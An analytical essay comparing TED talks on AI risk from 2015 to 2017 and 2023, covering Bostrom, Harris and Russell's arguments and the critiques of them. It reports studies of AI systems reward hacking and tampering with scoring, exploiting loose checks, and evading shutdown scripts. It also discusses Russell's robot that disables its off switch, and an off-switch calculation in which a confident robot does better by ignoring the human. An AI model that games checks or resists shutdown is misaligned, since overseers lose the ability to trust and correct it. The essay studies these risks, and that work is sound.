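# TED talks on AI risk: 2015 to 2017 compared with 2023

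## The talks, the stage and the years between them

TED is a nonprofit organisation that holds conferences and posts films of the talks online for free. Several TED speakers have argued that machines more intelligent than people could escape human control, with consequences as bad as human extinction. The three earlier talks came before the current generation of AI products: the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris's *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017). The 2023 talks came less than a year after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT. The two that deal most directly with the same danger are *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the problem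 since 2001, and *How to keep AI under control* by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark.

The two groups of talks appear to show how the argument about AI risk changed between the two periods. How far to trust that comparison depends partly on how TED shapes a talk and on which TED event each speaker addressed.

### How TED makes a talk

TED began in 1984 as a conference on technology, entertainment and design. By the time TED (2023) announced its first event on AI, it had published hundreds of talks from its annual conferences and was offering programmes in more than 100 languages. It invites its speakers and limits them to about 18 minutes. They address a live audience without interruption. Sometimes the host, often Chris Anderson, the head of TED, then asks them questions on stage. TED edits the recording and publishes it with a transcript, usually weeks or months after the event.

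The physician Eric Topol, in *The TED AI Conference*, described how TED prepared his 2023 talk for release. TED's fact-checkers asked for a copy of nearly every paper he had cited, more than 25 in all, and turned down one because it was a preprint, a paper released before peer review. A published talk has therefore had some fact-checking, though no fact-checker can verify a forecast about machines that do not yet exist. TED also chose the title of his talk, which Topol thought a poor fit, so titles are weak evidence of what a speaker meant to stress. Yudkowsky's talk went online with a question as its title, although he had told the audience flatly that everyone would die on the present course.

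The time limit probably matters more. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he learned on a Friday that TED wanted him, and he had six minutes and no slides. He told the audience that with more time he would have explained why current training methods will not produce a friendly or obedient superintelligence, and he referred them to a list he had published elsewhere. A TED talk may therefore leave out an argument only because the speaker lacked time. Yudkowsky filled in a little of his when he answered the host's questions, explaining how an AI might reach from the internet into the physical world and why it would want to. This exchange takes up almost half of the video, which runs to 10 minutes 32 seconds in TED's *Artificial intelligence* playlist.

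### Where and when each speaker appeared

Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky spoke at TED's main annual conference, which covers fields from science to the arts. In 2023 it ran from 17 to 21 April in Vancouver, and MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson* reports that almost two thousand technologists, scientists, entrepreneurs, educators and artists attended the session on AI. Harris spoke at TEDSummit, which TED held separately from its main conference.

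Tegmark appeared at TED AI in San Francisco, the first TED conference on AI alone. Sam and Walter De Brouwer organised it with TED, and anyone could look for tickets on Eventbrite. All the talks, more than 30 of them, took place on 17 October 2023, and panels and workshops followed on the 18th. TED listed Tegmark among the speakers, and *At TED AI 2023, experts debate whether we've created “the new electricity”* (2023), a report in Ars Technica, places him in the first block of talks on the 17th.

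Yudkowsky probably spoke on Tuesday 18 April. Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) places him in Session 2, a morning devoted to AI, and Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023), from the Wednesday of that week, describes a show of hands about AI on Tuesday. The date is not certain because the Axios article also mentions "Monday's talks".

| Speaker | Occupation | Event | Recorded | Published | Length | Views (date of count) |
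|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Philosopher, University of Oxford | TED2015 | March 2015 | 27 April 2015 | 16:31 | 4,632,705 (undated) |
| Harris | Neuroscientist, author and podcast host | TEDSummit | June 2016 | 29 September 2016 | 14:27 | 6,197,515 (undated) |
| Russell | Computer scientist and textbook author | TED2017 | April 2017 | 15 May 2017 | 17:35 | 1,465,832 (undated) |
| Yudkowsky | AI researcher, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | TED2023 | Probably 18 April 2023 | After 7 May 2023 | 10:32, with questions | – |
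| Tegmark | Physicist and AI researcher, MIT | TED AI | 17 October 2023 | By 22 December 2023 | 10:16 (podcast) | – |

Around 7 May 2023, a channel belonging to TEDx, TED's family of independently organised local events, posted the film of Yudkowsky's talk early (bayesed, 2023, *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). It disappeared before TED released its own version.

View totals keep growing for years, so they are a poor guide to which talk reached more people in its own time. Another copy of TED's data lists 5,024,015 views for Harris, over a million fewer than the table. Neither figure is dated, and nor are the counts for Bostrom and Russell. The figures do show that each of the earlier talks drew millions of views.

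### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though definitions vary somewhat. Bostrom used "human-level machine intelligence" to mean the ability to do almost any job at least as well as an adult human. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, whom Topol credits with coining "AGI", requires it to do every cognitive task that people can do. Jobs may include physical work, and "almost any" is a lower bar than "every", so two people who forecast AGI for the same year may be forecasting different things.

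A superintelligence is a machine much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chess programs have long been able to beat any human player, but they do not qualify because they can only play chess.

The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that AI's abilities could rise very fast once machines are good enough at AI research to help build better machines, which would be better still at the same work. Bostrom illustrated it with a scale on which AI climbs slowly, over many years of hard work, to the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot", and a few moments later passes the physicist Ed Witten. The danger does not depend on this hypothesis. Yudkowsky did not mention an intelligence explosion in his prepared talk; he expected companies to produce something smarter than humanity at some point by building ever larger systems, perhaps with another breakthrough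 or two.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people actually want. This is difficult because a system pursues whatever its designers specified or rewarded, which may differ from what they intended. On stage, Yudkowsky described alignment more grimly, as the task of shaping a powerful artificial mind so that it "does not kill everyone". That is a much less demanding goal than giving people what they want, and he thought nobody was close to achieving it. Bostrom spoke instead of the control problem, which is how to make a superintelligence safe for the people who build it.

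A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained by reading part of a passage and predicting what comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, to make the right continuation slightly more likely. After a huge number of repetitions, the model can write, translate, answer questions and produce computer code, although nobody programmed those abilities individually. Companies usually train it further using people's ratings of its answers. Engineers can inspect every number and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular reply. This is what Yudkowsky meant when he called modern AI systems "giant, inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers".

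### From 2014 to 2023

Bostrom spoke at TED in March 2015, the year after he published *Superintelligence*, which made the same case at length. He gave modest examples of systems that could learn: programs that translated between languages and programs that taught themselves old Atari video games. He told the audience that AI was still nowhere near a human's ability to learn and plan across different fields. That November, The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), noted that AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door.

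In March 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and many specialists had expected human champions to keep winning for years longer. Harris spoke three months after the match, and Russell opened his talk the following spring with Lee Sedol's defeat. For an audience in 2017, this win at a board game was the most vivid evidence available that AI could progress faster than expected.

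Two months after Russell spoke, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design that large language models are based on, so none of the earlier speakers could have mentioned it. In 2023, Yudkowsky's "wild guess" was that building something smarter than humanity would take between zero and two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a markedly stronger model, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, published the "pause letter". It called for a six-month halt to the training of systems more advanced than GPT-4, according to *Summary: The Case for Halting AI Development*, a forum post about a podcast interview with Tegmark. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the signatories. The letter did not bring about a halt, but it was less than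 four weeks old when TED2023 opened, and Yudkowsky could refer to a "six-month moratorium" without explaining it.

In *TED, AI, and the test of time*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024) recalled 2023 as the first year AI was a central focus at the TED conference. Marcus and Yudkowsky spoke in the same session, which opened with the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman demonstrating new ChatGPT features. Axios reported that most of the audience raised their hands when asked whether AI excited them, and most raised them again when asked whether it scared them. By September, Anderson was calling AI coverage the most important part of TED's mission for the foreseeable future.

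### What five talks can support

No speaker belongs to both groups. If Yudkowsky sounds more alarmed in 2023 than Bostrom did in 2015, the contrast alone cannot show that events alarmed anybody, because the two men may have disagreed all along. Evidence that a person changed their mind has to come from what that person said or wrote at other times. Both 2023 speakers took up the subject before ChatGPT. Yudkowsky dates his work on alignment to 2001, long before the earlier talks. Tegmark's institute was already publicising the subject when Tucker Davey summarised Harris's argument for its website in *Sam Harris TED Talk* (2016).

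Yudkowsky's prepared remarks took about a third of the time Bostrom had, and he put them together in a few days. Bostrom could spend a minute on the history of AI research and about two more on why neither an off switch nor a sealed software environment could reliably contain a superintelligence. The shorter length of Yudkowsky's talk is not evidence that he had a weaker argument, and some differences in tone may not reflect differences in belief.

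The audiences also differed. Bostrom and Russell spoke at general conferences where AI was one of dozens of subjects. Yudkowsky also spoke at a general conference, but his audience had just watched Brockman's demonstration, followed by talks on what such systems get wrong. Tegmark's audience had chosen a conference about AI, with speakers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the chip company Nvidia. A speaker in October 2023 could leave out much of the explanation that Bostrom had needed, regardless of either speaker's view of the danger.

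## Bostrom and Harris: safety must be worked out before superintelligence arrives

Bostrom spent most of his sixteen and a half minutes explaining why machines could overtake people and why that would be dangerous. Harris covered much of the same ground a year later, in fewer steps and with more alarm. Both concluded that people must work out how to make a superintelligence safe before anyone builds one. Bostrom thought this was possible and suggested how to begin, whereas Harris had no solution.

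### Bostrom's argument

In the transcript on Amara, Bostrom begins with how recent the modern world is. If the Earth had formed one year ago, humans would be ten minutes old and the industrial era two seconds old. Technology is the immediate cause of this sudden change. To explain the underlying cause, Bostrom shows the audience the faces of Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 symbols, and the physicist Ed Witten. Their brains have much the same design. Witten's is larger and may be wired a little differently, but the differences cannot be very complicated because only about 250,000 generations have passed since their last common ancestor. Relatively minor changes therefore separate an ape that breaks off branches from a species that builds intercontinental missiles. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) had already credited humanity's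 dominance to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth.

If small changes to a brain could do so much, replacing the brain with something better might do far more, and Bostrom argued that machines have much more room to improve. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times a second. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 100 metres a second at most, but in computers they can approach the speed of light. A brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. These comparisons suggest that physics permits something far more powerful than a brain, but not that anybody knows how to build it. Bostrom conceded that the brain still had tricks that no machine could match.

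Bostrom expected AI to take a long time to reach the human level and then to pass it within moments, like a train that does not stop at "Humanville Station". He worried about the power this would give AI. A chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man of the same weight, yet the future of chimpanzees depends more on what people do than on what chimpanzees do. The future of people would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. A superintelligence would also be a better inventor than any human, so it could quite rapidly develop technologies that might otherwise have taken people a very long time, and its preferences would shape how the world used them.

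Nothing guarantees that those preferences would be good. Bostrom asked the audience to think of intelligence as an optimisation process, meaning something that steers the future towards a particular set of outcomes. A system can be very good at steering and still head for an outcome that people would find worthless or horrible. Suppose its goal is to make humans smile. While the system is weak, it does useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it finds that a more effective method is to take control of the world and fix people's faces into permanent grins with electrodes. In another of his examples, a machine has to solve a hard mathematical problem and turns the planet into a giant computer to do it. People might interfere with the calculation, so the machine has a reason to act against them even without hostility.

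Bostrom called these "cartoon examples" and did not expect things to go wrong in those particular ways. His point was that anyone who builds a powerful optimiser must make sure its goal includes everything they care about. He illustrated this with the myth of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and so turned his food and his daughter to gold.

Bostrom argued that people might not be able to switch off a superintelligence, because they might have come to depend on it, as they depend on the internet, which has no single switch. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals also had good reasons to stop humans and never managed it. Humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence would be better at this. Sealing the machine inside a secure computer could fail too, because software has bugs and people can be tricked, and ordinary hackers already exploit both.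 Bostrom argued only that nobody should be confident that confinement would work forever.

The machine therefore has to be safe even after it escapes, which to Bostrom meant that it must share human values. He thought it hopeless to write those values down as a list, let alone in a programming language. He proposed building an AI that uses its intelligence to learn what people value, and that is designed to be motivated to pursue those values or to do what it predicts people would approve of. He said he was "fairly optimistic" that this could succeed. The technical problems seemed difficult to him, but less difficult than building a superintelligence.

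The risk is that somebody will learn how to build a superintelligence before anybody has learned how to make one safe. Bostrom therefore wanted researchers to solve as much of the control problem as possible in advance, though he accepted that some of it might have to wait until engineers knew the design of the machine.

### Harris's argument

Harris issued a challenge. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming, he said in TED's transcript, must find a fault in one of three assumptions:

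1. Intelligence consists of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will keep improving their intelligent machines.
3. Human beings are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence.

If all three claims hold, people will eventually build machines far more intelligent than themselves. Harris supported the claim about information processing by pointing to the brain, which consists of atoms and can think flexibly about many subjects. He defended the claim about continued improvement with an image of two doors. Behind one, progress in hardware and software stops permanently. Harris argued that intelligence is so valuable that people would give up improving it only if civilisation were destroyed, for example by a nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact. Behind the other door, improvement continues until machines are smarter than people and begin to improve themselves.

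Harris's two doors leave out a deliberate decision to stop. Without a catastrophe, a society could ban the most powerful AI systems and keep improving its medical software and phones. Harris dismissed this idea briefly, saying that there was "no brake to pull". He may have been right that governments and companies would not stop, but his talk gave little evidence for that forecast beyond the value of intelligence. In his 2023 talk, Yudkowsky called for such a ban.

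Harris also claimed that the rate of progress does not matter because any progress will eventually lead to superintelligence. This is mathematically wrong. If each year's improvement is half the previous year's, the total can be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which keeps growing but never passes 1. Harris needs a reason to think that progress will not level off below superintelligence. Human brains show that the ceiling on intelligence is at least as high as the human level. To argue that it is higher, he placed the mathematician John von Neumann on a line with ordinary people and a chicken, and said it was overwhelmingly likely that the line went much further. Bostrom's comparison of neurons and transistors supports this better than anything in Harris's talk.

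Harris used ants to show why superintelligent machines would be dangerous. People do not hate ants and sometimes step over them on the pavement, but they destroy them "without a qualm" when an anthill stands where a building is to go. Machines could treat people with similar disregard. The comparison illustrates harm without malice well, but Harris used it to support a more extreme claim, that "the slightest divergence" between the machines' goals and human goals could destroy humanity. A builder who pours concrete over an anthill does not care about ants at all, whereas an AI whose values differed only a little from ours might still place enormous weight on human lives. The largest gap in Harris's argument is that he does not explain why small errors would grow into indifference.

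Harris addressed the suggestion that machines will share our values because people will connect them directly to their brains. He replied that building a superintelligence alone is probably easier than also completing the neuroscience needed to join it to a human mind, and that companies and governments that believe they are in a race will do the easier thing first. Like Bostrom, he feared that superintelligence would arrive before people had worked out how to make it safe. He added that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could bring mass unemployment and extreme inequality, and that even a rumour of one might panic rival states.

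Bostrom and Harris differed on remedies. Bostrom presented safety as a research problem that might be solved if work started early enough. Harris told the audience, "I don't have a solution to this problem," and recommended only that more people think about it, perhaps in something like a Manhattan Project. He was more interested in the failure of intuition that kept people from being afraid. At the start of the talk he predicted that most of his listeners would find a terrifying and likely scenario "kind of cool". He argued that nobody would enjoy a talk that told them their grandchildren would probably starve in a global famine, yet death by science fiction is fun to think about. He admitted that he could not summon the right emotion either. A listener who accepted his whole argument would have left with a better sense of the danger but little idea of what to do about it.

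### Twenty thousand years in a week

In his talk, Harris imagined a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he said, so the machine should think a million times faster than the people who built it. In one week it would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work.

Harris's multiplication is nearly right. A million weeks is about 19,165 years, which he rounded up by about 4% to 20,000. His later claim that a six-month lead amounts to 500,000 years uses the same factor. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Bostrom's 2014 book had already described a machine thinking up to a million times faster than a human. Bostrom's hardware figures would allow a larger factor, since a transistor switching a billion times a second is five million times faster than a neuron firing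 200 times a second.

But this ratio compares one transistor with one neuron, and a thought takes a great many of either. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections, all working at once. As a crude illustration, if a program had to update every connection 200 times a second, it would need 20 quadrillion operations a second. With circuits that each perform a billion operations a second, the machine would need 20 million of them working in parallel to think at human speed, and 20 trillion to think a million times faster. This overstates the requirement, because most neurons fire far less often and a machine need not imitate a brain. Still, how fast a machine thinks depends not only on clock speed but also on how much computation each thought takes and how much of it can happen at the same time. Today's language models have a large speed advantage over a person typing, but they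 write dozens or hundreds of times faster, not a million.

Harris could also reach his total with a million copies of the machine, each working at human speed, which would together do about 19,000 years of work in a week. This defence is more plausible than the one he gave, since copying software is easy if enough hardware is available. But the result would be different, because later discoveries build on earlier ones, and a million researchers with one week cannot wait for one another's results as a single team could over 19,000 years.

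The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised a further objection in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, where he listed Harris among the people who expected AI to become superhuman. Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that a lack of intelligence is all that holds back progress. Nobody can discover how cells age just by thinking about the existing literature, however cleverly, because the data are contradictory or missing and somebody has to run the experiments. A machine might do thousands of years of thinking in a week, but a cell culture would still be only a week older. The objection is strong for medicine but much weaker for mathematics, where progress may depend on thinking alone.

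Speed might also be worth little to a machine that is not clever enough to use it. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016) observed that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. This is a fair warning about faster chips, but it doesn't apply to Harris's example, in which the machine already has the abilities of a research team. *AGI Safety Literature Review* replies that an AI might also have better ways of representing problems, and that a working emulation of a human brain would start with more than a dog's abilities. Somebody must still build the clever machine first. If they do, Harris's argument does not depend on the machine being a million times faster than people, because at a hundred times human speed it would still do almost two years of work in a week.

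More thinking does not always produce better results, however, so a week's output from a fast machine might include a lot of aimless reasoning. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that models performed better with a larger reasoning budget. But when it compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were about as accurate, and their mistakes were much less consistent.

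### Whether intelligence is a single scale

Both speakers placed minds on a line, Bostrom from a mouse to Witten and Harris from a chicken to von Neumann. Kelly objected to the line itself and named Bostrom's version of it. A squirrel remembers the locations of thousands of acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator is a genius at arithmetic. If intelligence consists of many abilities that vary separately, Kelly argued, "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also thought that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that did everything could not beat specialised minds at their own tasks. A few weeks after Russell's talk, TED's ideas site published Kelly's *Why we need to create AI that thinks in ways that we can't even imagine* (2017), which describes human intelligence as a small part of the range of possible minds.

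The computer scientist Ed Felten answered with an example from baseball in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Playing centre field takes several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is still far better at it than Felten, because they all beat him at every one of those skills. A machine could outclass people in the same way whether or not intelligence is a single quantity. This seems to me a decisive answer to the claim that the phrase is meaningless.

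François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made the related objection that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his own institute, MIRI, that most of those possible problems contain no pattern at all, while the real world is full of patterns. He gave the example of a biased coin. After M heads and N tails, a rule due to Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), or about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. A rule that always answers 73% does slightly better if the coin's true rate happens to be 73%, but Laplace's rule adjusts to do well with any coin. A person is more general still and notices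 when heads and tails strictly alternate, which Laplace's rule cannot detect. In this sense one mind can be more general than another without being perfect at everything, and Yudkowsky added the example that humans can walk on the Moon while octopuses cannot.

Evidence from language models has since suggested that their abilities are related but that a single scale does not fully describe them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews studies of whether models that score well on one test also score well on others. In one study, a single general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variation in test results. Another, which covered 34 tasks, separated comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, and found that comprehension correlated moderately with the other two. These studies may miss abilities that nobody thought to test.

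The objection weakens Bostrom's train metaphor. Felten expected machines to pass people gradually, in one dimension after another, and he noted that they had been ahead in some and behind in others for years. If he is right, "Humanville" is a wide region rather than a station, and people will see machines cross parts of it before they cross the whole. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argues that an intelligence explosion requires superiority only in the tasks that go into making AI better, not in every domain. A machine's desire to improve itself is not enough to set one off, because those tasks may be hard to improve. Progress would then depend on the hardest of them.

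Walsh doubted the explosion for similar reasons, though he did not deny that AI could become superhuman. One of his six arguments was that nothing special happens at the human level. A supporter of Bostrom can reply that people are the ones who build AI, so a machine that matches them can join in the work. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered all six arguments and concluded only that runaway growth might not happen but probably would. None of this is a reason to expect people to stay ahead, but it does make Bostrom's "few moments" the least secure part of his argument about capability.

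### Whether competence brings good goals

Bostrom's argument is also vulnerable where it moves from intelligence to goals. The orthogonality thesis, the idea that the two can vary independently, proves rather little on its own. If there is "no necessary connection" between them, a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible, but we still don't know how likely one is when people have trained the machine, tested it and tried to correct it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is suitably cautious, concluding only that if most possible goals give an agent a reason to seek power, nobody should be extremely confident before release that a particular agent will not seek it, however intelligent it is.

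Some critics reject the premise that intelligence can be separated from values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls an absolute separation highly unrealistic. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence carries values from the start. That may be true of animals, but it does not solve Bostrom's problem. A wolf's intelligence carries values too, and they are still dangerous to sheep. The argument would be reassuring only if it showed that training gives machines values compatible with human ones.

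The philosopher David Thorstad offers a better objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He grants that power would help with many goals but denies that this shows what an agent will do. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Bostrom's smiling-faces machine has only one goal. To argue that an ordinary flaw in a machine's goals would end human control, one must show that the flaw is so severe that the machine would accept that outcome in pursuit of its goals.

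Thorstad doubts that modern systems are flawed to that degree. The smile example makes sense if programmers have to write a goal as a bare formula, but language models understand what instructions mean. He tried a similar example of Russell's on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model by then far from the best. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for the right moral reasons. Known cases of machines learning the wrong goal are also much less dramatic. In one, an agent that was supposed to open chests learned to collect keys and ignored the chests.

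This is the best current argument against examples like Bostrom's, but what a model says it would do is weak evidence of what it does. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 sometimes tampered with the scoring of programming and research tasks instead of doing the work. This happened in only 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task. After one such attempt, METR asked the model whether its plan matched what the user intended, and it answered no in all ten trials, so the cheating evidently did not come from misunderstanding the request. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference.

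More training in reasoning appears to make this worse. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not want. In one, the file describing a task is empty, and the model can pass a loose automatic check by inventing an answer. Every leading model they tested exploited such openings at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, and the rate of exploitation rose by 32% to 170%. Some of that increase may reflect skill, since the weaker models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, but becoming more capable did not make the models more faithful to what people wanted.

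None of these models tried to take over anything, and METR described the cheating it saw as relatively benign and easy to spot. The results support Bostrom's premise that competence does not guarantee good goals, but not his scenario in which a superintelligence told to make people smile takes control of the world and puts electrodes in their facial muscles.

Bostrom's "really strong optimization process" would also have to pursue its goal steadily, and the evidence on this point is against him. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities. Most models were reasonably good at estimating the height of a block when that was the whole task, but much worse when the estimate was one step towards a larger goal. Hägele and colleagues split models' errors into bias, which is consistent, as when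 a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next (error = bias² + variance). The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. On the hardest questions, larger models were often less consistent in their mistakes than smaller ones, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

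The study's experiments had clear right answers, however, and the researchers believe the goals were not badly specified. They worry that when a goal is badly specified, the resulting bias will come to account for most of the models' errors as the models grow more capable and their other errors shrink. The goal in the smile example is badly specified, so the study does not refute it.

Other experiments suggest that values vary less freely in practice than the orthogonality thesis allows in principle. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, showed that training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can lead to many others. Models that had learned to write flawed code also declared themselves Nazis, according to *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the If Anyone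 Builds It site, the companion to a book Yudkowsky co-wrote. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that general badness is a more stable and efficient solution for a model to learn than the narrow fault alone, and that experts surveyed beforehand did not predict that the bad behaviour would spread.

This could be good news, because if bad behaviours occur together, good ones may too. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the original finding, discussed this possibility in an interview with Qureshi (2026). The companion site treats it as a positive but minor update, useful mainly with relatively weak AI. The surprise at the finding is less encouraging, because Bostrom wanted machines whose values would match ours in every situation they might meet, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict how one round of training will change a model's behaviour elsewhere.

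Bostrom proposed building a machine that would learn what people value and be motivated to act accordingly. Language models have made a good start on the learning, largely from human writing, and the smile example is now much less convincing as a story about misunderstanding. METR's tests exposed the weakness in motivation. Bostrom named motivation as a requirement in his talk but didn't explain how anyone would meet it.

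## Russell: build machines that are unsure what people want

Two years after Bostrom's talk, Russell presented a design at TED for a machine that would learn what people value. He thought the danger came from how his field had always defined AI, as machines that intelligently pursue whatever objective people give them, and he wanted to change that definition. He ruled out stopping AI research because he was an AI researcher and wanted to continue.

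### Why a coffee robot would resist shutdown

Like Bostrom, Russell warned that people may state an objective that leaves out something they care about, and both men illustrated this with King Midas. Russell gave a more everyday example in 2020 on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, in the episode *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. If an earthquake has brought down the bridge, a passenger who said "take me to the airport" doesn't want a 200-mile detour that gets her there an hour after her flight has left. A human driver knows when to give up, but the stated objective alone gives a machine no basis for doing so.

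Russell's diagnosis also covered the off switch. Suppose a robot's objective is to fetch coffee. To plan well, it has to consider how it might fail, and one way is that somebody switches it off. It can improve its chances by disabling the switch, and perhaps by using a taser on the other customers in Starbucks. It doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, because it has to stay on to get the coffee. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," Russell said, and he told his listeners that this was the one thing to remember from the talk.

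Russell reached this conclusion by reasoning about an imaginary robot. Researchers have since tested language models, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the most comprehensive of these tests. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, evaded the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

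Thorstad doubts that this is much evidence about catastrophes. The task was harmless, a single model accounts for most of the stubborn cases, and a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The results fit Russell's argument in one respect, since models with a task to finish interfered with a shutdown that would have interrupted it. But a plain instruction changed what most of them did, whereas it would make no difference to Russell's coffee robot, which has only one objective.

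### The three principles

Russell proposed that a robot's only objective should be to realise human preferences, by which he meant how people would prefer their lives to be. The robot should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them mainly by observing people's choices.

A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. It can infer that a person would do so only if it was doing something wrong. It does not know exactly what counts as wrong, but its objective gives it reason to avoid doing wrong, so it should allow the shutdown. Being switched off then gives it information about what people want.

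Russell then said that people are hard to learn from because they behave badly and make mistakes. A robot therefore has to infer their motives and not just copy their behavior. If a passport official takes bribes to send his children to school, the robot should help him send them to school. Lee Sedol mistakenly played a move that lost him a game, but he did not want to lose. A machine can understand this only if it has a model of the limits of human thinking, which Russell expected to be very complicated.

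Russell said that probably the hardest part is that there are so many people. A digital assistant serving only one user might delay somebody else's plane to get the user to his anniversary dinner. A household robot built to serve everybody might refuse to cook for its hungry owner because people in South Sudan were in more urgent need. Russell was looking to economists, sociologists and moral philosophers for help.

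Russell was more hopeful about the supply of evidence about human values, because so much of what people have written describes people doing things and others getting upset about them. He also thought companies had a strong incentive to get human values right early, since a single robot that cooked the family cat would end the domestic robot industry. That incentive is stronger for faults that customers can see than for faults that stay hidden until a machine is too powerful to correct.

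### The off-switch game

Russell told the audience it was possible to prove that people are better off with a robot of this kind than without it. The proof had appeared the previous November in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote.

Their game has one robot and one human. The robot has three options: take an action at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's payoff is the same as the human's. The human knows whether the action is good or bad for her, but the robot has only probabilities for the possible values of U.

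If the human allows every good action and stops every bad one, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

The first term is the good the robot would give up, on average, by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse. If the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly better.

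Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. A human who always chooses correctly allows the action only if it is good, so waiting for the human to decide yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

If the human chooses wrongly 20% of the time, waiting yields 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, which still beats acting. But if the robot is also 99% sure the action is good, acting yields 9.8 and waiting yields only 0.99 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.2 × 10 = 7.9, so by its own estimate the robot serves the human better by ignoring the switch.

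| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human's error rate | Act | Switch off | Wait for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 99% | 0% | 9.8 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 20% | 9.8 | 0 | 7.9 |

More generally, if the robot's confidence is p and the human's error rate is e, acting yields 10(2p − 1) and waiting yields 10(p − e). Waiting is better only when e is less than 1 − p, so the robot defers only when it expects the human to be wrong less often than it would be by acting.

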